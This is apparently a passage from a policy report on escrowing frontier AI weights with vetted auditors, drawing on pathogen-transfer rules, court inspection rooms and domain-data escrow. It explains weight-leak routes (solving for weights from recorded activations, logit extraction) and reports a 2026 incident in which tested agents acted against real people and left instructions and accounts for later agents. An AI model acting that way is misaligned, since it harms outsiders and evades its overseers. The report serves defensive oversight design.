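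Harris used the credentials of a real laboratory, but the laboratory had not placed the order. A call to one of its managers would probably have exposed him. An employee of an approved audit firm could try the same trick, so the certifying authority should confirm every request with someone senior at the firm who is not on the audit team.

### The rules that followed

The case prompted Congress to require controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens and toxins, which US law calls select agents. The Federal Register's *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (1996) set out the procedure, which took effect in April 1997:

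1. The sending and receiving laboratories register with the government or a body it has authorised, and accept inspections.
2. Each names a responsible official, who should not be the person sending or receiving the material.
3. The sender, the requester and both officials sign a form stating the material, the quantity and the proposed use.
4. Before shipping, the sender's official checks the other laboratory's registration, the requester's employment there and the proposed use.
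5. If anyone cannot confirm these details or suspects another purpose, they immediately tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency.
6. The receiving laboratory confirms delivery within 36 hours.

Harris would have needed the signature of a responsible official at his employer, and ATCC would have had to contact that official before sending the vials. A fraudster could still forge the signature, but contacting the official would make the forgery much harder to get away with.

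The 1996 rule did not cover possession, so a laboratory that already held a dangerous microbe had no duties under it until it transferred some. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002) extended the controls to possession and use. A final rule in the Federal Register (2005) replaced the original transfer requirements.

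The government now vets individuals as well as laboratories. Under eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins*, nobody may have access to these materials until the Attorney General has done a security risk assessment and health or agriculture officials have approved the person. "Access" includes the ability to gain possession, so a technician who can open the freezer may need approval even if they never do an experiment. Approval lasts at most three years. Officials can refuse anyone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of being a foreign power's agent, and that person can appeal.

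A weights depository should adopt the same broad definition of access and apply it to system administrators and key holders as well as auditors. It should also adopt two American provisions that save time. One allows officials to speed up an assessment for a good reason, such as a short visit by a prominent researcher. The other allows a person's approval to be shared with another laboratory for a fixed period.

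Vetting cannot catch everyone. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, worked with anthrax in his job at an Army laboratory. A certificate should therefore never entitle an auditor to access the weights alone.

### Exports that the government approved

In the 1980s ATCC also supplied dangerous microbes to Iraq. According to Fox News' *Types of biological samples given to Iraq*, a May 1986 shipment included three strains of anthrax for the University of Baghdad, which UN inspectors later linked to Iraq's biological weapons programme. After the sales became a scandal, ATCC's spokeswoman said in Military.com's *IRAQI BIOWEAPONS MADE IN VIRGINIA* (2003) that ATCC could never have sent the samples without the Commerce Department's approval.

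Unlike Harris, the university was a real customer. The government had authorised the sales, but it misjudged in doing so. Senator Donald Riegle, then chairman of the Senate banking committee, complained that officials had approved such exports from at least 1985 to 1989 despite knowing that Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, according to a press report reproduced by Cambridge Clarion.

The Commerce Department's job includes promoting American exports, so it had a reason to say yes. The body that certifies auditors should not also be responsible for promoting the AI industry or using AI in defence. If the depository's staff suspect that a certificate is being misused, they should be able to delay opening the deposit for two working days while a judge considers the matter, but not refuse to open it themselves.

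A depository can also release material without the required approval. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration alleged that ATCC exported microbes without the required licences on 58 occasions between 1993 and 1996. ATCC had reported the exports itself, and the government suspended the $290,000 penalty. The certifying authority for weights should regularly compare the certificates it has issued with the depository's log of openings, so that it can find unapproved openings without relying on the depository to report them.

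### Why a declaration of independence is not enough

AI developers commonly choose and pay the firms that audit them. For example, six companies' voluntary pledges to hire external auditors leave the choice of auditor to the companies. An auditor hired this way could truthfully declare that it owns no shares in the developer and has no relatives on the staff, yet still worry that it would lose next year's contract if it wrote a harsh report.

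The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had this problem with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides better evidence of what helps. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In an experiment, the researchers instead randomly assigned auditors to one group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories also cut their pollution.

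The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factory. Checking a pollution reading is also much easier than checking an auditor's judgement about a language model. There is still a strong case for copying all three changes, because each addresses a different reason for leniency and none costs much compared with a frontier audit.

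An example shows how much the choice of auditor could matter. Suppose that ten teams are qualified to audit a model, and that their chances of reporting a certain serious flaw range evenly from 50% to 95%. A developer that knew this could choose the team with a 50% chance, whereas a team drawn at random would have an average chance of 72.5%. If two different teams were drawn at random and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would report the flaw is about 93%. Both teams could work during the same opening, although each extra person in the room adds some risk of theft.

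The certifying authority should therefore keep a list of approved teams, as the EPO once did, and choose from it at random after excluding those with conflicts of interest. The levy on developers that pays for the depository should also fund the teams' work. To keep the list current, approval should expire after three years, as it does for people who work with select agents. Teams that refuse an assignment should have to explain why, because a pattern of refusals could reveal that a developer was pressuring them.

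### Skills, money and other ties

The EPO's rules are designed for one expert who can do most of the work. A frontier audit may need people who can examine activations, fine-tune models and judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. The authority should approve a team with a named leader and vet each member. The team needs experience with large models, but it doesn't need its own computers because it will use the depository's.

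Few people have these skills, and many of them have worked for a frontier developer or received money from one. Banning everyone with such a connection could leave nobody to do the audits. The rules below would exclude the most serious conflicts, though the exact periods are a matter of judgement.

| Tie to the developer or a direct competitor | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Shares, options or a job offer | Excludes the person until they give it up |
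| Employment within the past two years | Excludes the person |
| Consulting fees within the past two years | Exclude the team |
| Free computing time or model access | The team discloses it; the authority excludes a team that depends on it |
| A grant from a donor with a large stake in the company | The team discloses it; the authority decides |
| Previous audits of the same developer | Allowed, but no more than three in a row |
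| Public criticism or praise of the company | Allowed |

Team members should also agree not to take a job with the developer for a year after the audit, because hoping for one could influence them as much as a fee would.

Publishing the full list of approved teams and their interests would let journalists and other researchers spot undeclared ties, but it would also help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to bribe or threaten. The CDC refused to publish its database of registered laboratories partly because commenters feared it would be a "roadmap" for terrorists. A reasonable compromise is for the authority to publish the names of the firms and their financial interests, and to give the names of individuals only to the developer, the depository and the regulators.

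### Foreign auditors, academics and courts

A person should not get access solely because of the institution they work for. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) exempts public universities from the institutional security assessment, but their researchers still need individual approval. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* limits access to people whom the registered laboratory considers to have a legitimate need. It makes sense to require both individual approval and a legitimate need for access to deposited weights.

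| Requester | Should it have access to the deposit? |
|---|---|
| The regulator's own staff | Yes, with a judge's approval |
| A foreign regulator | Yes, through a team that the host country has already vetted |
| An academic | As a member of an approved team, but not for general research |
| A court | Through an approved expert whom it appoints |
| Police or intelligence services | Only to investigate a specific incident, with a court order |
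| A journalist or campaign group | No, but it can ask the regulator to order an audit |
| A competing developer | No |

A deposit is too dangerous to use as a general research facility, because the expected harm is $5.5 million a day. Academics will object that restricting access shuts out the people most likely to invent better auditing methods, but those people can develop their methods on models with public weights and then join a team to apply them.

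Foreign auditors are harder to accommodate because the host government will insist on vetting them and could use the vetting to exclude a country it disagrees with. If each participating country nominated ten auditors in advance, it would at least learn before an emergency whether the host was rejecting too many. The host should have to explain any refusal to a judge with security clearance and accept a replacement, though a hostile host could still keep auditors out.

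Courts sometimes need evidence from a deposit when no regulator has asked for it, for instance when a user sues over an injury. Judges already have experts examine secret source code on isolated computers. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, the plaintiffs' lawyers searched training data on machines that OpenAI provided, and in November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased some of their search results. The lawyers said they had no reason to think this was intentional, but they had to redo a week's work. An independent depository would avoid that risk. The court's expert should pass the same security and conflict checks as any other auditor, and the judge should first consider whether querying the developer's own copy would settle the question.

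### Objections and deadlines

A developer should have the right to object to an auditor, since it may know about a connection to a rival that the authority has missed. The British procedure is a good starting point because the applicant can object but an official decides. The grounds for objection should be limited to a conflict of interest, a security concern, a lack of relevant skill or a mistake in the certificate. A developer that thinks the audit is unnecessary should challenge the order in court, and this should not delay the choice of team.

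Britain's one-month limit would be acceptable for a routine audit but far too slow after a serious incident. For incidents, the developer should have 24 hours to object, and the authority should decide within 72 hours of the request. These deadlines are feasible only if the teams have already passed their security checks. Key holders can begin travelling while the authority considers the objection, so the process need not delay opening the deposit by much. If the authority misses its deadline, the request should go automatically to a judge. It should never be approved by default, because an attacker could then gain access by overwhelming the authority with requests.

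Under Rule 11, the depositor learns about a release only after it has happened. An AI developer needs notice before the release so that it can object. In most inspections, advance notice would give the company time to hide evidence, but here the developer cannot change the sealed copy because someone else holds it. The developer could still change the live service before the auditor compared it with the copy. When an audit depends on this comparison, the auditor should collect answers from the live service before the authority notifies the developer.

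## Running the audit and reporting its results

Once the certifying authority has approved a team, the key holders travel to the depository and the audit can begin. Each day the deposit is open adds to the risk of theft, even when the team isn't running tests. The team should therefore write its tests, get its software approved and rehearse the audit on a public model before anyone decrypts the deposit.

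### A session from start to finish

1. The certifying authority and the team sign a written scope. It lists the deposit's number and hash, the questions, tests, software, people and dates, and the kinds of result that may leave the room.
2. Staff check the encrypted file against its hash. Three of the five key holders combine their shares on a machine with no outside connection.
3. Staff decrypt the package onto new drives and check every file against the signed list.
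4. They load the model and run the sample inputs. If the outputs don't match, the team records the failure before anyone tries to fix it.
5. The team runs the tests in the scope.
6. A reviewer from outside the team examines everything the team wants to take out.
7. Staff encrypt the deposit again under a new key, because the old one has been whole in one machine, and destroy the working copies.
8. The team leader, the depository and an outside inspector sign the log.

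When the team thinks of a new test during the audit, the authority should approve it the same day if the scope already allows that type of test. But a team with permission only to ask the model questions should need a new decision before fine-tuning it.

Deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the drive, and copies also end up in temporary files and crash reports. Staff should encrypt the working drives with a key that exists only in the machine's memory. Switching the machine off then makes the drives unreadable, and staff can shred them afterwards.

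The reviewer in step 6 cannot catch everything, since a dishonest auditor could hide weights in an ordinary table of results. Limiting the total size of the auditor's output helps, because a cap of 100 MB would let out at most 0.005% of a 2 TB model. But 100 MB of text could also hold about 25 million tokens of the model's answers, at about four characters per token, which could help someone train an imitation. The limit for text should be much lower, perhaps 1 MB, which is still far more than a report needs.

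The extracts might contain instructions aimed at any AI tool the reviewer uses to read them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* deals with the same problem in grant applications by screening them for hidden instructions and recording what the screening finds, so that nothing is removed unnoticed.

The log should make later changes obvious. If *e*ᵢ is the latest entry and H is a hash function, each entry gets a hash that also depends on the one before:

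*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Changing an early log entry changes every later hash, so a regulator who holds the last hash can detect the change. The grant paper proposes a signed, dated record that links the hashes of the input, the model and the scoring rules to the output, and each test's entry should resemble it. Such a record shows that the team ran the agreed test on the right model, but not that the test was any good.

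### What each type of test could leak

The certificate should state which types of test the team may run, because they expose the model to different degrees.

| Test | What the auditor learns | What could leak | What may leave the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | How the model behaves | Dangerous answers; with exact probabilities, some of the weights | Scores and reviewed extracts |
| Reading activations | What happens inside the model as it answers | With enough of them, the weights | Scores and charts |
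| Fine-tuning | What the model could do after further training | A more dangerous copy, and the recipe for it | Scores |
| Reading training records | Where a behaviour came from | Training methods, data sources, personal information | A written finding |

Queries are the safest form of access, but they can still reveal something about the weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models through the public interface for less than $20. Their method used information about token probabilities, so exact probabilities should not leave the room.

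Activations look harmless because they are different numbers from the weights, but they can give the weights away. Much of a neural network consists of multiplying a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to get a new list *y*. An auditor who records *x* and *y* for enough tokens can put them side by side in two tables, *X* and *Y*, and solve for the weights:

*Y* = *WX*, so *W* = *YX*⁻¹

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 represents each token as a list of 16,384 numbers between layers. For a square table of weights of that width, recordings of 16,384 sufficiently different tokens, or about 12,000 words of text, would be enough to recover the weights, apart from rounding errors. The recordings would take up about 1.1 GB, twice as much as the table itself, so they would not help anyone get around a limit on outgoing data. But a reviewer who would never approve the release of a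 drive full of weights might approve one full of activations, so the same rule should apply to both.

Fine-tuning creates a new model, which may comply with requests the original refused. Many fine-tuning methods save only the changes to the weights, in a file small enough to overlook. The file is useless without the original weights, but anyone who had stolen those elsewhere could use it immediately, so it must not leave the institution either.

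An auditor can remember a useful training technique after leaving, so two auditors should read the most sensitive training records together, and neither should take notes on settings or code.

### What the auditor promises

Under Rule 33 of the European Patent Convention, as the European Patent Office words it, a recipient promises to use the microbe only for experiments and not to pass it on. These promises last until the application fails or the patent expires. They also cover derived material, meaning anything that still has the characteristics essential to the invention. Otherwise a recipient could alter the strain slightly and give away the altered version.

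For a deposited model, "experiments" should mean the tests in the audit's scope. An auditor should not use the model to write software or do research, even to save time on the audit.

The European definition of derived material depends on resemblance, which works poorly for models. A heavily fine-tuned copy may behave differently from the original and still be dangerous, while two unrelated models may behave alike. Origin is a better test, so derived material should include any file computed from the deposited weights and any model trained on the deposited model's outputs.

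| Item | Derived? | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy, or a file of changes to the weights | Yes | Staff destroy it |
| Compressed copy | Yes | Staff destroy it |
| Raw activations | Yes | Staff destroy them |
| Model trained on the answers | Yes, wherever the training took place | The team may train one only in the room, and staff destroy it |
| Small probe for detecting lies | Yes | It may leave after review |
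| Scores and the report | No | They may leave after review |

The session log shows which files inside the room came from the weights, but not whether somebody later trained a model elsewhere on answers from the audit. Comparing the two models' answers might not prove it either. The limit on text is the main protection against such training.

Rule 33 makes an exception for derived material that must be deposited for a patent procedure, and audits need a similar exception. If a fine-tuned copy is the best evidence of a serious danger, the depository should seal it as a new deposit, because destroying it would leave the developer free to dispute the finding.

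Two other parts of the European rule would be unsafe for weights. First, like the British exception for the Crown, the rule favours governments. A person using a microbe under a compulsory licence, which includes government use in the public interest, is exempt from the promise to use it only for experiments. Second, an applicant who made the deposit can release people from their promises by a signed statement at any time during the proceedings, according to the European Patent Office's *Waiver under Rule 33(2) EPC*. A developer should not have that power on its own, since the promises protect everyone whom a stolen model could harm.

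### Tests that hide the model and the questions

For a fixed set of tests, the auditor may not need to handle the weights at all. *Attestable Audits*, by researchers at the University of Cambridge, uses trusted execution environments to keep the model secret from the auditor and the questions secret from the developer. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and its data.
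2. If the model is too large, the developer compresses it inside a protected environment, which certifies where the smaller version came from.
3. A new environment starts, creates an encryption key and publishes a signed statement of the software it is running.
4. The developer and the auditor check the statement, then send the model and the tests in encrypted form.
5. The environment runs the tests and releases a single overall result, with a signed record linking it to the hashes of the model and the tests. The record goes into a public log.
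6. When a customer later uses the model, another environment checks that its hash matches the audited one, and shuts down if it doesn't. Each answer comes with a signed record that links it to the audit.

A customer who gets a harmful answer could use that last record to show a regulator that the audit had missed something.

The researchers tried this on Amazon's cloud with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge; XSum, which asks for summaries of articles; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke offensive replies. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on an AI chip.

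| | Protected, 4 cores | Unprotected, 4 cores | Unprotected, 8 cores | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary score (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Protection itself slowed the run only slightly, but it roughly doubled the price because the protected environment needed a larger machine. Most of the slowdown came from using ordinary processors instead of an AI chip. The paper puts the overhead at 21.7 times the cost of an AI chip, but that ratio matches the unprotected run on four cores. The protected run cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip and was about 110 times slower. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes nine minutes instead of five seconds.

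The researchers expect AI chips with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. But they noted in 2025 that such chips could not yet work together in one protected environment, which a frontier model would need. They attribute the compressed model's lower scores to its precision and a shorter input limit. These lower scores are another reason to audit the version customers use.

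Everyone involved still has to trust the maker of the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Running the same audit on several makers' hardware would let each party choose which result to believe, but it would also give thieves more places to attack, and breaking into any one of them could leak the model or the questions. The design relies on encrypted memory to protect against people with physical access to the hardware, but the attacks described earlier defeated that protection on Intel and AMD systems, two of the alternatives the paper suggests. Customers might also extract parts of the model through their prompts.

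The method suits routine tests on the developer's own machines, where it could make opening a deposit unnecessary. It is less suited to open-ended investigations, because the team needs to see individual answers before deciding what to try next.

### Secure rooms in copyright cases

Auditors will also need to inspect training data, most of which stays with the developer. US copyright plaintiffs have already inspected training data under court supervision. In the *New York Times* and *Daily News* case against OpenAI, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved detailed terms for the inspection room in its *Stipulation and Order* (2024). Some of those terms would suit deposited weights well, but others would give the developer too much control.

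| | Terms for OpenAI's training data | Suggested terms for deposited weights |
|---|---|---|
| Place | OpenAI's offices, or a secure site of its choice | The depository |
| Hours | Business hours, with overnight searches on request | Day and night, to keep the opening short |
| Software | OpenAI approves it, with seven days' notice | The depository approves it, mostly in advance |
| Devices | No phones, cameras or drives | The same |
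| Notes | Counts and file names allowed, but no copied data | The same, and no code or settings |
| Observation | OpenAI may watch from outside the room, only to prevent copying | The depository watches |
| Extracts | OpenAI has seven business days to supply them or object; a judge settles disputes | The depository's reviewer decides within two days |
| People | Named five business days ahead, and sign in and out | The same, after vetting |

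The plaintiffs also got an unmonitored room nearby with internet access. Audit teams would need a similar room for private discussions. In March 2025 the same court approved another *Stipulation and Order* (2025), with almost identical terms for data Microsoft had used to further train OpenAI's models.

The inspection of OpenAI's data began badly. In a joint letter to the judge that November, The New York Times and Daily News (2024) said that their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the room and had been disrupted nearly a dozen times in the first week. The publishers accused OpenAI of refusing to install some software and shutting down searches in progress. OpenAI replied in the same letter that the publishers' consultants had overloaded the system with badly written searches and requested hundreds of irrelevant programs, including some that did not exist. Both sides agreed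 that the searches had turned up millions of matches.

The letter does not show who was at fault. A neutral operator with its own logs probably could have determined this, and would have had no incentive to slow the search. It would also have kept backups of the auditors' work, including search results like those OpenAI's engineers erased two weeks later.

Several courts later let data out of the room or relaxed its rules. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported that a magistrate judge in a separate case, brought by authors in California, first approved inspection on a computer cut off from all networks. In January 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to produce a complete dataset used to train GPT-4. OpenAI had offered only documents of 20,000 words or more, and the authors objected that this would miss some of the copying. The judge still required a new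 security plan, filed under seal, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce* (2025).

In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025), authors suing Anthropic agreed to inspect its training data and source code in an offline room with a short list of data-analysis programs. By July the judge had let them use external devices, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz scores discovery victory v Anthropic to get discovery of financial info* (2025). In March 2026 the New York court also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million records of its models' output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

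A judge can reasonably risk releasing a copy of training data, because a leak would mostly hurt the developer and the people whose work or information is in it. Leaked weights could endanger everyone, so an audit room needs enough computing power and good enough tools that a team never has a convincing reason to ask for a copy.

### When testing causes harm

Outside testing has caused security incidents in 2026. Besides the break-ins that Anthropic reported, the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents the institute was testing acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The most serious attempts failed, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

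The institute had given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had also had the developers' filters switched off, and it made both choices so that it could measure the models' full abilities. It wrote that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. The behaviour began on 25 July, but staff discovered it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. They stopped it within about an hour.

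If a test needs something like the internet, the depository should build an imitation inside the room, with copies of the tools and websites the test requires. If a test needs the real internet, the team should run it on the developer's copy and leave the deposit sealed. Someone outside the team should watch each test and have the power to stop it. Staff should reset the machines between runs, because one of the institute's agents left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

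If a test harms an outsider, several organisations may share the blame. The depository controls the network, the auditor chooses the task, and the developer trained the model and may have known about the behaviour that caused the harm. A victim should not have to work out which of them was at fault. The law should make the depository compensate the victim first, because it is best placed to prevent an escape, and let it recover the money from an auditor who exceeded the approved scope or a developer who hid a known danger. The levy on developers could pay for insurance. Auditors who stayed within the approved scope should not be personally liable, or few qualified people would take the work.

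### What the depository should publish

Budapest Rule 9.2 forbids a collection from confirming that it holds a microbe, except to someone entitled to a sample. WIPO explains that tying disclosure to entitlement spares the collection from checking whether the patent application has been published. The secrecy does little harm because the published patent identifies the deposit. The public has no similar way to learn about a deposited model, so the depository has to publish the information itself.

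| Information | When to publish it |
|---|---|
| Deposit number, date and model version | When the model is released |
| Hash of the weights, and commitments for shorter files | When the model is released |
| Result of the latest loading test | After each test |
| Dates of an opening, who ordered it and why | After the deposit is sealed again |
| Audit report | After the redaction review |
| Planned dates and key holders' names | Never |

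Publishing the dates of planned openings would help a thief choose when to attack. Past dates are much less useful for that, and they let the public see whether a deposit meant for emergencies has become a routine research tool. Announcing an opening only afterwards could cause alarm, so the depository should also give the reason, even if it is just "scheduled audit".

For unreleased models, the depository should publish only the total number it holds across all developers. This would reveal almost nothing about any one company, but legislators would learn from a sudden rise that developers were using many more powerful models internally.

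The Budapest rules also entitle anyone who receives a sample to a statement on whether the microbe is still alive. If it tested as dead, they can ask how the collection ran the test. An auditor should have the same right, because a model that won't load may be damaged, or the depository may have used the wrong software.

### What the auditor may publish

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report. A developer with that power can remove almost anything embarrassing, since most of what an investigator learns is non-public. The law should instead let an auditor publish the following without the developer's consent:

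- which version the team tested, and how it confirmed this
- the types of test, the number of attempts and the results
- anything the developer failed to supply
- the team's conclusions, including any disagreement within the team

The developer should see the draft before publication and have seven business days to request redactions, as OpenAI had for extracts in the *Times* case. It should be able to object only to trade secrets and dangerous details. The certifying authority should rule on the requests within three more days. If the developer does not respond in time, the auditor can publish.

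Protecting a trade secret rarely requires removing a whole finding. The auditor can give a range instead of an exact size, or write "licensed medical text" instead of naming the supplier. Dangerous details need more care. A report could state that the model gave substantial help with a weapons task in 12 of 50 attempts, but leave out the task, the prompts and the answers. If the auditor finds a way around the developer's filters, it could publish the method once the developer has fixed the problem, but instructions for a weapon should stay secret permanently.

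Developers will be tempted to call an embarrassing result dangerous to get it redacted. The authority should therefore never let a redaction hide the existence or seriousness of a finding. Each redaction should be labeled with its reason, either secrecy or danger, and the regulator should get the full text.

A reassuring result needs as much explanation as an alarming one. Suppose a team tries *n* times to provoke a certain failure and never succeeds. Setting the earlier formula for missed checks, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5% gives the highest failure rate *p* still reasonably consistent with the result:

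*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the audit team sees no failures in 300 attempts, the model could still fail about 1% of the time, or 10,000 times in a million similar requests. That estimate assumes that the team's prompts resemble those of real users. Reporting only "we found no failures" would leave many readers far too confident.

### Reporting a severe risk

The auditor should have a duty to report immediately, before the audit report is finished, any strong evidence that the model can help cause mass casualties despite its safeguards, that it sabotages tests or tries to escape, that someone has stolen the weights, or that the developer deliberately deposited the wrong model. The auditor should not wait to be certain, because a false alarm does little harm if only a few officials hear of it at first.

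| Who must know | When | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator and the judge who supervises the deposit | Within hours | The full finding |
| The developer's security chief | The same day, unless the judge allows a delay | Enough to fix the problem |
| Owners of systems at immediate risk | As soon as the regulator has checked the finding | Enough to protect themselves |
| Regulators in other participating countries | Within 72 hours | The type of danger and how serious it is |
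| The public | Once there is a fix, or after 30 days | A summary without dangerous details |

Telling the developer quickly is usually right, because only its staff can change the live service. A delay makes sense if the developer is a suspect and might destroy records that are not in the deposit.

The finding should go to more than one authority because a government may prefer to keep it quiet. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, officials in the host country might want their own hackers to exploit those flaws before anyone fixes them. Auditors can partly avoid this problem by testing the model's hacking skills on software whose flaws are already public. If the model still discovers a new flaw, the auditor should have a legal duty to report it to the people who maintain the software.

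No contract should be able to prevent these reports, and a developer should not be able to sue an auditor who makes one in good faith. The auditor must still use the channels in the table. An auditor who posts the dangerous details online should lose that protection, even if the warning is correct.

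## Loss, transfer and the end of a deposit

An audit may take a few weeks, but the depository may have to keep the weights for decades. During that time the copy can decay, and the depository or the developer can go out of business.

### How long to keep a model

Rule 9.1 requires Budapest deposits to be stored for at least 30 years and for at least five years after the latest request for a sample. WIPO explains that neither side can shorten this term. A request in year 29 therefore extends storage to year 34. The 30-year minimum is longer than the term of a patent, which is normally 20 years.

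No patent determines how long a model deposit must last, so its term should depend on how quickly the model becomes less useful to audit and less dangerous if stolen. Its audit value may fall slowly, because a lawsuit can be filed or a hidden backdoor discovered years after the developer retires the model. The potential harm from theft usually falls faster, as public models catch up.

Suppose that having the copy available is worth $5 million in the first year and that this value halves every three years. Suppose also that a theft would at first do $100 billion of harm, and that the sealed copy has the one-in-86,000 annual risk of theft estimated earlier. If the harm halves every *h* years, the copy is worth keeping after *t* years as long as

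5 × 2^(−*t*/3) > 1.16 × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

with both sides in millions of dollars a year. This leaves out the cost of storage.

| Years after deposit | Value for audit | Expected theft harm, halving every year | Expected theft harm, never falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 million | $1.16 million | $1.16 million |
| 5 | $1.6 million | $36,000 | $1.16 million |
| 10 | $500,000 | $1,100 | $1.16 million |
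| 20 | $49,000 | $1 | $1.16 million |

If public models soon catch up with the deposited model, the risk of theft becomes negligible, and the cost of guarding the drives determines when to end the deposit. If they never catch up, perhaps because other developers keep weapons knowledge out of their training data, the copy stops being worth keeping after about six years, so the models that stay dangerous longest may need the shortest terms.

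A reasonable default term is ten years from the day the developer stops using or selling the model. EU product liability law normally gives injured people ten years from when a product went on the market, so most claims would arrive in time. The certifying authority should review the term every five years by comparing the deposited model with public ones. Only an approved opening or an unfinished court case should extend the term. In the Budapest system a request alone can extend it, but under that rule anyone who kept asking could keep a dangerous file in existence.

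### Replacing a damaged copy

Article 4 of *Budapest Treaty Full Text* requires a culture collection that cannot supply samples to notify the depositor promptly and explain why. The depositor then has three months from receiving the notice to send a replacement. The depositor must enclose the old receipt, the latest statement that the culture was alive, and a signed statement that the new culture is the same as the old one.

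A replacement sample keeps the original deposit date unless it arrives late or the original sample was already dead when the collection first tested it. In either case, the replacement gets the date of its arrival, which can endanger the patent.

The signed statement is only an allegation, and the original culture may no longer be available for comparison. A living culture can also change. If that happens at ATCC, the depositor must make a "supplemental deposit" with a new number and date, according to WIPO.

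For a file, the registered hash can show that a replacement is identical to the original, which a signature cannot. A replacement with the same hash should keep the original deposit date, whether it comes from the developer, a cloud company or the depository's second copy in another city. Checking the hash does not take three months, and a developer that still has the file could replace it within a week. The rule about dead samples is still worth keeping, so a package that has never loaded should not get a deposit date until it does.

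Hash functions can weaken over such long periods. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, 22 years after the function was published. The depository should therefore register a second hash, computed with a newer function, while the first is still reliable.

### When the depository closes

If a collection stops performing its duties, Rule 5.1 of the regulations published by WIPO requires the government that vouched for it to transfer the samples and files to a substitute, make sure the failing collection tells depositors, and notify WIPO. The substitute keeps a record of the old deposit numbers. But the duty to transfer deposits applies only "to the fullest extent possible", and WIPO warns that there is "no absolute guarantee" that a particular deposit will be moved.

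The closure of In Vitro International in 1991 tested this rule. When the US government vouched for the company in 1983, the company had five microbiologists and 200 cultures, six of them for US patent applications. According to the letter WIPO circulated, it charged up to $610 per deposit, or about $20 a year for the 30 years it had to store each one. WIPO reported that in March 1991 the government planned to leave the old deposits with the company.

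That plan lasted less than three months. On 24 May the company wrote that it could no longer continue at all, and within four weeks the government had moved everything to ATCC, also in Maryland. The government was still informing depositors on 25 June, according to its letter in WIPO's notice. The letter mentions no losses, but gives no results from the viability tests ATCC had to run after the transfer.

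The move was quick only because a larger collection nearby could take everything. A regulator should not leave old deposits with an institution that is winding down. Japan's handover in 2012 was calmer. According to WIPO (2012), Japan gave at least five weeks' notice that its depository would pass from one national institute to another.

Encrypted weights are easier to move than cultures because nobody has to decrypt them. Guards can carry the drives to the substitute, which checks the encrypted file's hash while the key holders keep their shares of the key. An inspector then watches the old depository destroy its remaining drives. Rule 5.1 lets a depositor have an extra sample sent to a third collection and ask the failing collection to keep some samples. Both provisions would be dangerous for weights because either would leave an unnecessary copy, and the second would leave it with an institution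 that had just failed.

### What happened at RegisterFly

Compulsory escrow of computer files already exists for internet domain names. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit, approves registrars, the companies that sell names such as example.com. Registrars keep databases of who holds which name. If a database disappears, customers can lose control of their websites.

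ICANN's contracts required registrars to deposit copies of their databases, but ICANN had not made sure they did, according to ICANNWiki's *Data Escrow*. This became a serious problem in early 2007, when RegisterFly, a registrar with about a million domain names, was failing to renew names while its owners fought over the company. According to ICANN's *Registerfly and Registrars* (2007), customers reported losing hundreds of names, possibly thousands.

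On 21 February ICANN demanded the customer data. Six days later it sent two employees to RegisterFly's offices in New Jersey, but the company refused to let them in (ICANN, 2007). ICANN terminated the contract, but RegisterFly asked for arbitration, which prevented ICANN from moving the names to another registrar in the meantime. On 9 May, according to ICANN, a court held RegisterFly in contempt for failing to hand over complete data. The dispute over the names ended on 29 May, 97 days after ICANN's demand, when the registrar GoDaddy agreed to take them.

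ICANN began looking for an escrow agent only on 17 May 2007, when it published its *Request for Proposals for Registrar Data Escrow Service*. An AI law could fail in the same way if it required deposits but nobody checked that they had arrived. ICANN's current rules, in its *Registrar Data Escrow Specifications 2024*, are much stricter.

| ICANN's rule for domain data | Suggested rule for weights |
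|---|---|
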